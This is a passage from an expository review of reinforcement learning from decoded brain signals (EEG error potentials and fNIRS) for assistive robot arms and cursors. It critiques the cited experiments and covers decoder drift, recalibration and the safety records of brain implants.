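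With the noisy decoder, the straight route has two wrong steps and one correct one, for an expected h of −1.76. The detour has five correct steps, whose false alarms give an expected h of −1.50. The difference is only 0.26, so β must exceed about 7.7 for the arm to take the detour. At that weight, a single false alarm subtracts almost as much reward as the tea provides. The corrected reward lowers the threshold back to 1, though each report is still noisy.

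Xu and colleagues reduce the weight exponentially during training, using 3 exp(−e/80), where e is the episode number. This makes sense if the task reward is right but rare and the brain signal helps the agent find it, but less sense if the signal carries something that the task reward leaves out. With a perfect decoder and this schedule, β would fall below 1 after about 88 episodes, and the arm would go back to reaching across the laptop.

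### Using the decoder's uncertainty

Reporting only "error" or "no error" throws information away. If a decoder puts the probability of an error at 0.55 for one step and 0.95 for another, a threshold of 0.5 turns both into −1. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, instead uses the probability itself:

r = 1 − p

where p is the decoded probability of an error. The two steps then earn 0.45 and 0.05, so a doubtful detection has less influence than a clear one. Since 1 − p is never negative, longer episodes earn more, just as they do with +1 for no error. Kim combines the signal with a task reward, and in her simulation every episode had 1,000 steps, which removes any advantage from making an episode longer.

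The value p is the decoder's confidence that there was a mistake, not a measure of how bad the mistake was. A small detour might produce a clean signal and a p of 0.95, while a spilled cup might get 0.55 because the woman blinked.

Attempts to decode the severity of an error have had mixed results. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment with two people in which a decoder distinguished large errors from small ones with about 70% and 60% accuracy. In another, researchers told four people which errors to consider large before they watched a robot arm, and the decoder could not tell large errors from small ones. In a third study, researchers sent a cursor off course by 45, 90 or 180 degrees but could not confirm that larger deflections produce larger brain responses.

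### A model that stands in for the person

The woman can't watch forever, so a system can learn to predict her feedback. Knox and Stone's method, called TAMER, fits a model ĥ(s, a) to the feedback that a person gives for action a in state s. In a small grid, the model can be a table, which the system updates after each report:

ĥ(s, a) ← ĥ(s, a) + α [h − ĥ(s, a)]

The arm then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. This is Q-learning with γ set to 0, so the arm ignores later rewards. The reasoning is that a person who judges a step has already considered where it leads. If the woman disapproves of a step to the right because it leads away from the tea, the arm doesn't need to work out the consequences itself.

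A neural network used instead of the table can also generalise. After many reports, it might learn that the woman dislikes any step over the laptop, and apply this when she moves the laptop to another square. Xu and colleagues collect all their EEG feedback before training begins, and the agent then learns from the model. The model averages over many reports, which reduces random errors, but it will also learn any bias in them.

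While the woman is watching, she can react to an unwanted behaviour and the model will change. Once her feedback stops, the model stops changing, and the arm may find a behaviour she never saw that the model wrongly scores highly. Poole and Lee note that nobody is then there to correct such behaviours.

Reward models in RLHF normally learn from comparisons, but an ErrP is a response to a single event. According to Poole and Lee, a group led by Luo devised a way to get comparisons from ErrPs in 2018. A person watches two clips of an agent and silently decides which is better. The computer then picks one at random. If the person's brain produces an ErrP, the computer records the other clip as the preferred one.

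At the decoding rates from the maze experiment, the recorded preference would be correct 71.5% of the time. In the RLHF formula described earlier, a person prefers a clip 88% of the time if its reward is 2 points higher than the other's. Decoding errors would reduce that to 66% in the recorded comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them would estimate a difference of only about 0.7 points. The model would still rank the clips correctly, but it would underestimate how strongly the person prefers the better one.

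### Changing choices, values and memory

A false alarm in the reward can spread. It lowers the Q-value of one step, and later updates pass part of the drop back to the steps that led there. One alternative is to leave the Q-values alone and adjust only the choice of action:

choose the action a with the highest Q(s, a) + β · ĥ(s, a)

Suppose that early in training, the Q-value is 0.1 for left and 0.3 for right, while the predicted feedback is −0.30 for left and −0.73 for right. With β at 1, the totals are −0.20 and −0.43, so the arm goes left towards the tea. With β below about 0.47, it goes right. If the designer later sets β to 0, the arm relies on Q-values that contain no decoder errors. Poole and Lee call this method action biasing. In a related method, Q-augmentation, the adjusted value Q′ = Q + βĥ replaces Q, so the feedback can also affect learning.

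A system can also share control between two policies. With probability β, the arm follows the policy learned from the woman's feedback. Otherwise, it follows its own policy. Poole and Lee report that in experiments with deliberate feedback on two simple tasks, action biasing and control sharing preserved the early benefit of human feedback better than stronger interventions did.

Many agents also store past steps and train on them repeatedly, which gives the brain signal another way in. An algorithm with prioritised replay picks some stored steps more often than others, usually those whose outcome differed most from its prediction. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, adjust either this priority, the reward or the Q-value with one formula:

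n = (x + c · μ) · β

Here x is the original number, c is the decoder's confidence, and μ is a typical value for the kind of step the decoder predicts. Suppose the Q-value is 0.4 and the decoder is 70% confident the step was poor. If poor steps typically have a value of −0.5 and β is 1, the adjusted value is 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05.

Raising a stored step's priority from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the algorithm pick it 2.5 times as often. If the decoder was wrong, the agent wastes some training on an unhelpful step, but the reward stored with that step is still correct. A wrong priority is therefore less harmful than a wrong reward, though a correct priority also has less influence.

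### Working out the goal

All of these methods learn about actions. If the designer already knows how to reach every square, the woman's reactions only have to reveal which one she wants. The system can start with a probability for each possible goal and update it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | report) = P(report | goal) · P(goal) / P(report)

Suppose the arm is in the middle of the table, and tea and coffee are equally likely goals. The arm moves right and the decoder reports an error. The probability of this report is 0.73 if she wants tea and 0.30 if she wants coffee, so the probability of tea rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.30) = 71%. If the arm then moves left and the decoder reports no error, the probability of tea rises to 86%. If the decoder mistakenly reports an error for that move, it falls back to 50%.

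Inferring the goal takes far fewer brain signals than learning each action separately, because every step gives evidence about the same goal. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment by Iturrate's group on a 5 by 5 grid. The researchers first computed the best route to each of the 25 squares, then updated the probability that each square was the goal as four volunteers watched a cursor move. The cursor reached the intended square in 21 to 25 steps, whereas random movement would have taken 150.

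The same idea can replace calibration. In 2015 Iturrate's group had a system label the recorded EEG once for each possible goal, as if that goal were the right one. The labels for the true goal should separate the brain activity that follows wrong steps from the activity that follows correct ones, while the labels for a false goal mix the two. The system could therefore learn the decoder and the goal together. It reached its first correct target after an average of 165 steps, compared with 306 in simulations that calibrated the decoder first, but it reached more wrong targets, 1.5 on average compared with 0.1.

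Like the goal decoders described earlier, this method can only choose from the goals on its list. It also needs a good plan for each goal. If the woman reacts to the arm's speed, the method will still treat her reaction as evidence about which cup she wants.

### Which action was it?

A reward is useful only if it is assigned to the right action. With EEG, this is fairly easy when an agent moves in separate steps. Xu and colleagues analysed the 0.8 seconds after each move, and the moves were 1.5 seconds apart, so the windows did not overlap.

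Smooth movement has no obvious moment at which to look for a brain response. Iturrate's group therefore ran the decoder on overlapping windows of EEG in an experiment with a mobile robot and one volunteer. Checking repeatedly gives the decoder many more chances to be wrong. A decoder with 70% specificity that checked four windows a second would raise about 1.2 false alarms a second while the robot was making no mistakes. The group set a high threshold for reporting an error, which would reduce false alarms.

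Blood-flow signals are harder to match to actions. The fNIRS responses described earlier lag by 5 to 7 seconds, so an arm that moves every 1.5 seconds would make another three or four moves before the response to a bad move appeared.

TAMER divides the feedback among earlier moves according to how likely each is to have caused it:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the move ended to the time since it began

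The function f is the probability density of the delay. Suppose every delay between 5 and 7 seconds is equally likely, and each move lasts 1.5 seconds. Counting back from the response, one move took place between 4.5 and 6 seconds earlier, and the one before it between 6 and 7.5 seconds earlier. Each overlaps the two-second window of possible delays by one second, so each gets half of the credit, which is a penalty of −0.5. The latest three moves get no penalty.

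The harmless move will be penalized less over time if it sometimes occurs without the bad one. If the arm always moves up just before it crosses the laptop, more data from that same sequence can't show which move was bad, so the arm has to try other sequences. The shape of f, the assumed distribution of feedback delays, also matters. Poole and Lee report that in a bowling game with deliberate feedback, a network learned well when its designers assumed that all delays between 0.28 and 4 seconds were equally likely, but did far worse with a differently shaped distribution.

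Santaniello and colleagues avoid the problem of the delay by decoding 4-second stretches of fNIRS, and leave modelling it to future work. The arm on the table makes two or three moves in that time, so the decoded signal can show that the arm is doing badly but not which move was at fault.

If the woman reacts when the arm hits the laptop, the system must first attach her reaction to the collision. Later Q-learning updates can then pass the penalty back to the earlier step that put the arm on course for the laptop. If the system instead attaches her reaction to a harmless step after the collision, Q-learning won't correct the error and will pass the misplaced penalty back in the same way.

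### A reward that changes as the agent improves

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same state earns the same reward on average, but people's feedback also depends on what they have seen before. A group led by James MacGlashan found this when it had people judge agents whose behaviour was good, average or bad. A person may praise a clumsy route to the tea when the arm has only just stopped going for the coffee, but criticise the same route a week later.

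The group's method, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a correct step earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If the arm gets half of its steps right, the expected reward V is 0.5 and a correct step has an advantage of +0.5. Once it gets 90% right, the advantage of a correct step falls to +0.1, although the step is as good as before. COACH raises or lowers the probability of an action in proportion to the feedback, so feedback near zero barely changes the policy.

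An algorithm that adds up the same numbers as rewards might learn to avoid the route it knows best, because it would earn +0.1 for each correct step there and +0.5 for each correct step in a part of the table where it still performed poorly. MacGlashan's group studied deliberate feedback, but the problem is at least as serious for brain signals, because the responses discussed earlier depend partly on what a person expects. Stored feedback has the same problem, since a reward model may combine reactions to the agent on its first day with reactions to it after it has become much better.

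Error reports also become less reliable when the arm errs less often, because false alarms make up a larger share of them, as in the earlier example of the arm that froze. With the maze decoder, 71% of reported errors would be real if the arm erred in half of its steps, but only 21% if it erred in 10% of them. The expected rewards of −0.73 and −0.30 do not depend on how often the arm errs, so a system that averages many reports for each action can still rank the actions correctly. A system that undoes a step or changes its goal after a single report will do more harm as the arm improves.

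Graded rewards have a related problem, because a decoder's probabilities depend on how common errors were during calibration. Suppose errors made up 20% of the calibration data, and the decoder estimates a 50% chance that a certain brain response followed an error. If the arm now errs only 10% of the time, that chance falls to 31%, and the reward, 1 − p, should be 0.69 instead of 0.50. This correction requires an estimate of the arm's current error rate, which the system can get from the decoder's outputs only if the decoder's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

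## What have agents trained on brain signals learned?

In the three experiments by Iturrate and colleagues, each device started by moving at random and learned from a volunteer's brain responses how to reach a target. The cursor reached the target an average of 12 times in 100 moves, which took about four minutes. Moving at random, it would have reached the target about twice. A cursor that never took a wrong step would have reached it about 20 times, assuming all permitted starting positions were equally likely. The learning cursor could not have matched this perfect score, because the algorithm always chose at least a fifth of its moves at random to keep exploring.

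The simulated and real robot arms also reached about 12 or 13 targets per run, and they did no worse with targets in positions not used for calibration. The decoder stayed about equally accurate as the devices improved. This is somewhat reassuring, because people's reactions depend on what they expect and could have changed as the devices got better, but a few minutes is a short time for expectations to shift.

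The volunteers watched the device that was learning from them, unlike those in many later studies, but the researchers had assigned the target. Iturrate and colleagues write that the learned behaviour depends on the individual user's assessment. That is true in principle, but in this experiment any two attentive people with the same target should have judged every move alike, so swapping one volunteer's EEG for another's should not have changed what the device learned.

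### Live experiments after 2015

A person can also steer a device this way without intending to or knowing it. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) had people watch a cursor and used their automatic responses to its movements to guide it towards a target. The news site innovations-report compares the experiment to the party game in which children call out "hot" or "cold", except that the participants did not know they were giving hints. The result is weaker evidence of what people want, because "hot" again meant towards the target.

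Using brain signals to correct a robot proved harder. In 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had people watch a robot choose between two objects, and used the viewers' EEG to correct its choice. According to *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017), the decoder performed at around chance in the live test. Decoding was more accurate when the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, including with a classifier trained on all of a participant's live trials.

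In the same experiment, when the decoder made a mistake, the robot did the wrong thing in response, and the person watching could react to that as well. The researchers tried using these "secondary errors" as a second chance to detect the problem. The robot corrected only its current choice and did not learn to choose better next time.

The same is true of *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020), an experiment that included people with spinal cord injuries. Participants steered a robot towards a target, and in some trials the experiment took control away, so that the robot stopped and lifted its hand. If the decoder then detected an error response, the hand dropped 5 cm and the participant could steer again. If it detected none, the robot stayed still for the rest of the trial. The decoder was generic, not fitted to each participant.

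This is a sensible use of a brain signal because a missed response leaves the robot motionless instead of sending it somewhere worse. Detection was easier than it would be at home because the researchers had told participants to expect errors and shown them exactly what one looked like.

A 2021 study by Iason Batzianoulis and colleagues comes closest to learning what somebody prefers. Thirteen able-bodied people watched a robot arm pick up objects and move them past obstacles. How far the arm should stay from an obstacle is a matter of preference. A cautious person may want it to swing wide around a glass, while a more daring one may be happy for it to pass close by. When the decoder detected an error response, the system took it as a sign that the person watching did not like how the arm was passing the obstacle.

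The researchers combined these responses with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. The arm then used this reward function to change its route. They report that the arm adapted to a person's preference after fewer than five demonstrations.

In this study, each participant decided what counted as an error, and two participants could disagree without either being wrong. But the designers had decided in advance that the preference would concern how the arm passes an obstacle, so a participant who disliked the arm's choice of object could not have communicated that. Poole and Lee list an earlier study on inferring subjective preferences about robot trajectories from EEG.

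### Learning from people before training begins

Watching an agent learn takes a long time, so Xu and colleagues collected the feedback before training. They used a search algorithm to generate 10 or 20 routes through a maze, some good and some bad, and recorded people's EEG as they watched the routes. They then fitted a reward model to the decoded responses and used it to train a new agent without anyone watching.

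Their reward model starts from an assumption about how people judge. It gives every action a a value Q(s, a) in each state s, and supposes that the person would choose actions with the probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ sets how strongly the person favours the best one. This is called a soft-Q policy, because it usually picks the best action but sometimes picks another. Suppose the robot arm can move in four directions, left has a value of 1, the others have a value of 0, and τ is 0.5. The person would then choose left 71% of the time and each of the others just under 10% of the time.

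The algorithm then finds the Q-values that best fit the decoder's output. It treats the absence of a detected error after an action as evidence that the person would have chosen that action, which has probability π, and a detected error as evidence that they would not have, which has probability 1 − π. It chooses the Q-values that maximize the sum of these probabilities.

Suppose the person sees the arm move left from a certain square three times, and the decoder reports one error. They also see it move right three times, and the decoder reports two errors. The sum is

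2π(left) + [1 − π(left)] + π(right) + 2[1 − π(right)] = 3 + π(left) − π(right)

If the decoder reports left twice and right once in the same situation, the sum of the probabilities the policy gives to the reported moves is largest when the policy always goes left. The policy therefore learns the move reported most often. The more usual method, fitting the logarithms of the probabilities, would give left a probability of two thirds and right one third. Learning the majority move is less sensitive to an occasional false report, but if the decoder is wrong more often than right about some move, the policy will learn to make the wrong move every time.

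To get a reward from these values, Xu and colleagues run Q-learning's logic in reverse. The value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, so the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Because the values come from a few noisy examples, neighbouring squares can have inconsistent values, which makes the reward erratic. The researchers smooth it by adding the same number, t(s), to the value of every action in a state, which doesn't change which action is best there. They choose t to keep the rewards close to zero overall, and can use unlabelled moves as well as the ones people watched to do this.

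### What the maze experiment showed

When trained and tested on the same game, the decoder reached an AUC of 0.89 in the maze, 0.83 in Catch (where a cart catches falling eggs) and 0.77 in Wobble (where a cursor moves along a line to a nearby target). When trained on Catch and tested in the maze, it reached 0.81.

That last result matters because researchers can label someone's EEG in the maze only if they know which moves are correct, and if they know that, they don't need an agent to find out. In Catch the correct move is obvious, so a decoder trained there and transferred to a harder task could provide information that its designers did not already have.

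With 20 routes, the reward model helped the agent learn 2.25 times as fast as an agent without EEG. The model needed an average of 506 brain responses per participant, compared with 2,070 for a simpler method in which a person reacts to the agent's every move during training.

At one move every 1.5 seconds, 506 responses take about 13 minutes and 2,070 take about 52. Each participant's session lasted less than 15 minutes. The learning curves average ten training runs, and with new responses for every run, each person would have had to watch for more than eight hours, so the simpler method presumably reused recorded responses too.

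The learning results come from five participants. The researchers compared their reward model with a plainer neural network on only two of them, and the reward model did better for both. The agent without EEG also learned to solve the maze, because the game rewarded it for reaching the exit. Adding brain signals helped the agent find this predefined goal sooner.

Xu and colleagues also argue that EEG works better than asking people to label the moves by hand. They had people press one key for a correct move and another for a wrong one, and excluded anyone who labelled fewer than half of the moves. With 1.5 seconds between moves, the remaining people identified 53% of wrong moves and 74% of correct ones, while the EEG decoder averaged 73% and 70%. With half a second between moves, people identified 22% of wrong moves and 56% of correct ones.

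But the people pressing keys were anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The EEG participants were a different group, who sat in a laboratory and were presumably paying more attention. Before the removals, a quarter of the workers had labelled fewer than half of the moves even at the slowest speed. The result may therefore depend more on the use of online workers than on any property of brain signals, and a fair test would use the same people for both methods.

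In a 2023 study, Mathias Vukelić and colleagues trained a robot in a realistic simulation and compared EEG feedback with feedback that participants gave explicitly. The EEG feedback sped up learning and worked about as well as explicit feedback. That gives people who can press a button little reason to wear electrodes, but it could be a very good reason for people who can't.

### Robots trained on replayed EEG

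Some recent studies use no new brain recordings. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and put it elsewhere without hitting other objects. The EEG came from an earlier study in which 12 people had watched a different robot. The graded reward in Kim's thesis, 1 − p, comes from this experiment.

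The researchers compared three rewards. The first depended only on success and collisions. The second added an engineered reward for staying close to a path the researchers had defined as ideal. The third added the decoded EEG instead. The table gives the results for the last third of training.

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency (higher is better) | Deviation from the ideal path (lower is better) |
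|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| With the engineered reward | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| With the EEG reward | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Kim and colleagues call the EEG agent's performance comparable to that of the agent with the engineered reward. A gap of 15 percentage points seems too large to call comparable, although the results varied so much between runs that the true gap could be smaller or larger. The improvement over the first reward is clearer. The decoders used to achieve it were mostly between 70% and 90% accurate, and the researchers fitted each participant's decoder to the other eleven people's data.

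The arm cannot have learned what the 12 people thought of its route. They never saw the arm, the can or the lemon, so their brains could not have responded to the route, and nobody asked them how much distance they would like the arm to keep. The researchers nevertheless suggest that the EEG agent took less efficient paths because it was following the user's implicit preferences, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles.

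A replayed response is useful only if it is linked to what the arm is doing. If a program plays back an error response whenever the arm makes a mistake, the program must already have a rule for what a mistake is, and the recording adds realistic decoding noise to that rule's answer. If the recordings are played in their original order, the reward is unrelated to the arm's behaviour, and the better results need another explanation. For example, random rewards might have made the arm try more varied movements.

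Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched the recordings to the arm's moves. If they used a rule, the study is a useful test of how well a learning algorithm works despite a decoder's mistakes. An easy check would be to shuffle the recordings and train the arm again. If the success rate stayed the same, the decoded EEG could not have caused the improvement.

A follow-up by Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same 12 people's EEG to train a simulated seven-joint arm. The EEG-based reward was now 0.5 − p, so it was zero when the decoder rated both outcomes equally likely. The researchers varied the weight on this reward and kept the task reward the same.

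| Weight on the EEG reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

A moderate EEG weight helped, but a weight of 0.5 made the arm perform worse than it did with no EEG at all. In the first study, by contrast, the best results came at 0.7, the highest weight tried. The two studies used different reward formulas, so their weights may not be comparable. Anyone building such a system would still have to find the right weight by trial and error, and each trial takes a full training run.

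The agent with only the task reward scored 0.00 in the first study, where it trained for 150,000 steps. In the follow-up, it trained for 250,000 steps and succeeded in 22% of attempts. Part of the EEG's apparent advantage in the first study may therefore have come from stopping the comparison early.

The researchers also say that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but in their table, weights of 0.1 and 0.2 increased them and a weight of 0.3 reduced them slightly. At a weight of 0.5, collisions fell from 2.54 to 1.86, which the researchers interpret as a sign that strong neural feedback makes an arm cautious. The drop is weak evidence for that because the standard deviation was about 15 collisions.

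### Feedback from blood flow

Santaniello and colleagues call their approach NEURO-LOOP. Their first fNIRS study, described earlier, did not train an agent. The average F1 score was 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three, compared with 50% and 33% for guessing.

These scores apply to people whose data the classifier had already seen. On new people, the two-level classifiers averaged 49% across the six conditions, which is no better than guessing. Fitting them with a fifth of the new person's data raised the average to about 55%. Other models predicted the size of an agent's error. For people who watched the agents and whose data the models had already seen, these explained 77% of the variation on average, but they did not generalise to new people.

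Part of the drop may come from how the researchers cut up the recordings. Each example was a window of 5 to 7 seconds, and a new window began every 1 or 2 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If the researchers split the windows at random between training and test sets, the test set would have contained near-copies of the training examples, which would have inflated the scores for familiar people.

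In July 2026, Santaniello and colleagues used these recordings to train a simulated robot to pick up a block and place it on a table. The fNIRS data came from 21 people who had either watched a robot do this or steered it themselves. Each stretch of data was matched to a known state and to the action the participant had seen or made, so the replay problem in the EEG studies does not arise in the same form. However, the participants had not seen the new robot that was trained on their data.

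The new robot practised by itself and also trained on the recorded moves. In the control condition, it received the same moves without any brain data. This is a good comparison because any examples of a task can help a robot learn it. The researchers then let the decoder adjust one of three numbers, using the formula described earlier, and ran each version five times.

- Adjusting the Q-values helped most, as did adjusting all three numbers together.
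- Adjusting the priorities of the stored moves helped a little.
- Adjusting the reward made almost no difference.

The last result counts against the field's usual practice of putting brain signals into the reward. Santaniello and colleagues suggest the reason is that changing the Q-values affects the robot's behaviour more directly than changing the reward does. The learning algorithm may also be responsible. It reuses failed attempts by treating the block's final position as the goal and recalculating the reward to match, which could erase an adjustment the decoder had made. If so, the finding may not apply to other algorithms, and it need not conflict with the gains Kim and colleagues got from an EEG reward.

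The researchers also ran a version of the check that would have helped in the EEG studies, deliberately corrupting the decoder's output. As they added more noise, the advantage from adjusting the Q-values shrank towards the control, so the decoder's output does seem to have carried useful information. But adding the brain data no longer helped once the robot succeeded in more than about 20% of its attempts.

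Yet the information came from labels that the participants did not help create. A move counted as good if it agreed with the near-optimal policies of other agents that had already learned the task well. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not reflect what a participant thought, and suggest that future work try to capture people's preferences more directly.

### A known answer or a preference?

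Besides leaving preferences out, labels of this kind can train a decoder to misread them. Suppose the woman at the table dislikes it when the arm passes over her laptop, but the researchers label that move "correct" because it is the shortest route to the tea. Her brain produces an error response, and the decoder, which is trained to match the labels, learns to treat that response as a sign that the move was correct. The better the decoder fits the labels, the less its output reflects her objection. Her disagreement would appear in the results as a decoding mistake.

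Recovering a known answer is a reasonable first step, because researchers need one to tell whether the decoder is working. But describing the result as learning what a person wants is misleading.

Testing whether a robot arm has learned a person's preferences would need two people who want different things from it. For example, one might want it to carry the tea around the laptop, while the other wants the tea quickly. If the arm learns these preferences from their brain signals, it should behave differently for each person, and each should choose their own version over the other's without being told which is which. Swapping their recordings should also swap the arm's behaviour, whereas in most of the experiments above, swapping two participants' recordings should change only how fast the agent learns.

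The table sorts the main experiments on this basis.

| Study | Did the person watch the agent that learned? | Who or what defined "error"? | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | The target that the researchers assigned | Recovery of a known answer |
| Zander and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | The cursor's target | Recovery of a known answer |
| Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2017 | They watched the robot live, but it only corrected its choice | The correct object | Recovery of a known answer |
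| *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, 2020 | They steered the robot live, but it did not learn | A fault that the experiment triggered | Detection of a known fault |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | No, they watched routes generated beforehand | The correct moves in each game | Faster recovery of a known answer |
| Batzianoulis and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | The participant | Learning of an individual's preference about passing obstacles |
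| Kim and colleagues, 2025, and the follow-up | No, they had watched a different robot | Labels from the earlier EEG study | Tolerance of decoding noise |
| Santaniello and colleagues, 2026 | No, they had watched or steered an earlier robot | Near-optimal policies | Faster recovery of a known answer |

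## How reliable is control by brain signals, and what does AI assistance change?

The woman at the table needs an arm that works every day, including days when she is tired or in pain. Most of the experiments described so far were short, and researchers were in the room to fix problems. Over longer periods, decoders become less accurate and sometimes issue commands the user didn't intend. Software that guesses what the user wants can make up for many of these failures, but it may do what she usually wants when she wants something else.

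### Why decoders go stale

An electrode in the cortex that moves by a fraction of a millimetre can lose the signal from one neuron and pick up another's. *Neural Decoding for Intracortical Brain–Computer Interfaces* also lists broken electrodes and the reaction of the surrounding tissue as causes of changes in the recorded signal. In 2024, most of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of his brain within weeks of surgery. His cursor control got worse until the company changed its software.

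Signals drift even when nothing breaks. Wilson, Stein and colleagues measured this drift in 73 sessions with one man, T5, over about five years (*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, 2025). They distinguish changes in a neuron's average firing rate from changes in the direction it prefers. The neuron in the earlier example prefers leftward movement and fires 20 times a second on average. If its average rises to 25, it will fire 25 times a second when the user tries to move straight up, and the old decoder will add a leftward push that the user never attempted. Subtracting the new average fixes this. If the neuron's preferred direction changes from left to up, subtracting the average doesn't help, and the decoder needs new weights.

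Both kinds of drift were fast. Wilson and colleagues measured the ratio of the false push to the strongest push T5 normally produced. It averaged 0.24 on later data from the same session, but its median was about 0.79 after one to two weeks, which they say makes control almost impossible. The angle between the weights of two decoders reflects changes in preferred direction, and at 90 degrees the old weights would be useless. This angle was about 41 degrees within a session and 71 degrees after one to two weeks.

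Electrodes that don't enter the brain tissue seem to be steadier, though their signal is coarser, as described earlier. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS who used electrodes on the surface of the cortex to control a computer with six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports stable signals from an implant in a vein for a year in three people and for six months in two more.

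### Recalibrating without interrupting the user

To recalibrate, the user usually has to stop what they are doing and aim at a series of known targets. Wilson and colleagues instead infer the targets from the cursor's path during normal use. Their method, PRI-T, uses a hidden Markov model to estimate the intended target, which can't be observed directly, from the cursor's position and decoded velocity over time. The model assumes that people usually keep the same target from one moment to the next.

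Suppose a screen has two buttons, and a stale decoder is three times as likely to push the cursor towards the intended button as towards the other. After three pushes to the left and one to the right, the odds are 3³ / 3 = 9 to 1 that the user wants the left button. The system labels all four moments "left", with a weight of 0.9, and refits the decoder. The fourth label corrects the decoder's error, so a poor decoder can produce training data for a better one.

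T5 used the cursor for a month, with its weights recalibrated only by PRI-T. Other methods transform the new brain activity so that its overall pattern matches the old. Between pairs of sessions, they did about as well as PRI-T, but every method failed when the sessions were too far apart, so a system has to recalibrate repeatedly, starting each time from the last result. In simulations of this repeated recalibration, a pattern-matching method accumulated errors until it failed, while PRI-T kept working.

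Knowing when to recalibrate also helps. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* followed two people who used fixed decoders, one over 142 days and the other over 28. A measure of how far their brain activity had moved from its original pattern closely tracked how well they controlled the cursor (correlations of 0.93 and 0.72), and it could be calculated without knowing what they were trying to do.

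Card and colleagues report that T15 used his system at home on 444 of 653 days. His care partners needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up, and he then calibrated the cursor in a few minutes or less. After that, he could use the system for up to 19 hours without further help.

But recalibration can't bring back a signal that has disappeared. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes a woman with ALS in Utrecht who used an implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. She stopped after 7.5 years because control had become unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault. Her disease's progression may have been the cause.

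### How safe are the implants?

The longest safety record comes from BrainGate, the trial programme that T5 and T15 joined. Between 2004 and 2021, its investigators followed 14 people with implants for a total of 12,203 days, or about 33 years. Xing and colleagues count 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. This works out to about two events per person per year, and one serious event for roughly every five and a half years of implantation. About half of the events were skin problems around the incision or the plug in the scalp. Nobody was hospitalised or had the device removed because of an infection inside the skull.

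These rates count events, and one person can have several, so they don't give a new patient's chance of being harmed. Some events also had more than one cause. Two participants with old brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when they were not receiving preventive medication.

For implants in a vein, the evidence comes mostly from the SWITCH trial, in which four people had the device for 12 months. Scans found no blocked veins or clots, but with so few people, the true risk could still be as high as 53%. At that risk, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases among four people (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

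Damage can also go unnoticed. Researchers examined 980 electrodes on arrays removed from three people after 2.6 to 5.8 years, and found wear in the coating, insulation and tips. How closely the wear matched the electrodes' electrical behaviour depended on the material, so a steady signal doesn't prove that an electrode is intact. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* warns that removing an implant can tear brain tissue or cause bleeding if scar tissue has stuck to it, and that the field has no agreed removal procedure.

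Xing and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet rank the types of implant by safety. Regulators have started to approve implants anyway. China cleared Neuracle's for clinical use in March 2026 (Chu, *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, 2026). Approving one design before all of them can be compared is normal in medicine, but one company's safety record is weak evidence about another's device.

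EEG has almost none of these risks. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* mentions mild headaches, tiredness and occasional red skin. But control with EEG is much less reliable.

### Eyes, muscles and pain

Clenching the jaw can produce much larger voltages on the scalp than the brain does, and a decoder can also score well by detecting eye movements. A decoder that relies on eye movements would be useless to someone who can't move their eyes, and anyone who can would do better with an eye tracker.

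Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, designed a training task to keep the network from learning eye movements. The words "left leg" might appear at the upper right of the screen. If the participant attempted to move his left leg, the cursor moved to the upper right. His eye movements were then unrelated to which leg he was trying to move, so learning them would not have helped the network. When the researchers tried to work out the target's position from the trained network's internal activity, they did no better than guessing.

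The participant, S2, has a spinal cord injury that left his legs paralysed. On one day he had strong phantom pain, and the researchers could not fit a good decoder. They left that session out of their performance figures, so the figures describe his better days. S2 told them that decoding got worse as his pain got worse, and someone who depends on a device may need it most on painful days.

### People who can't get control

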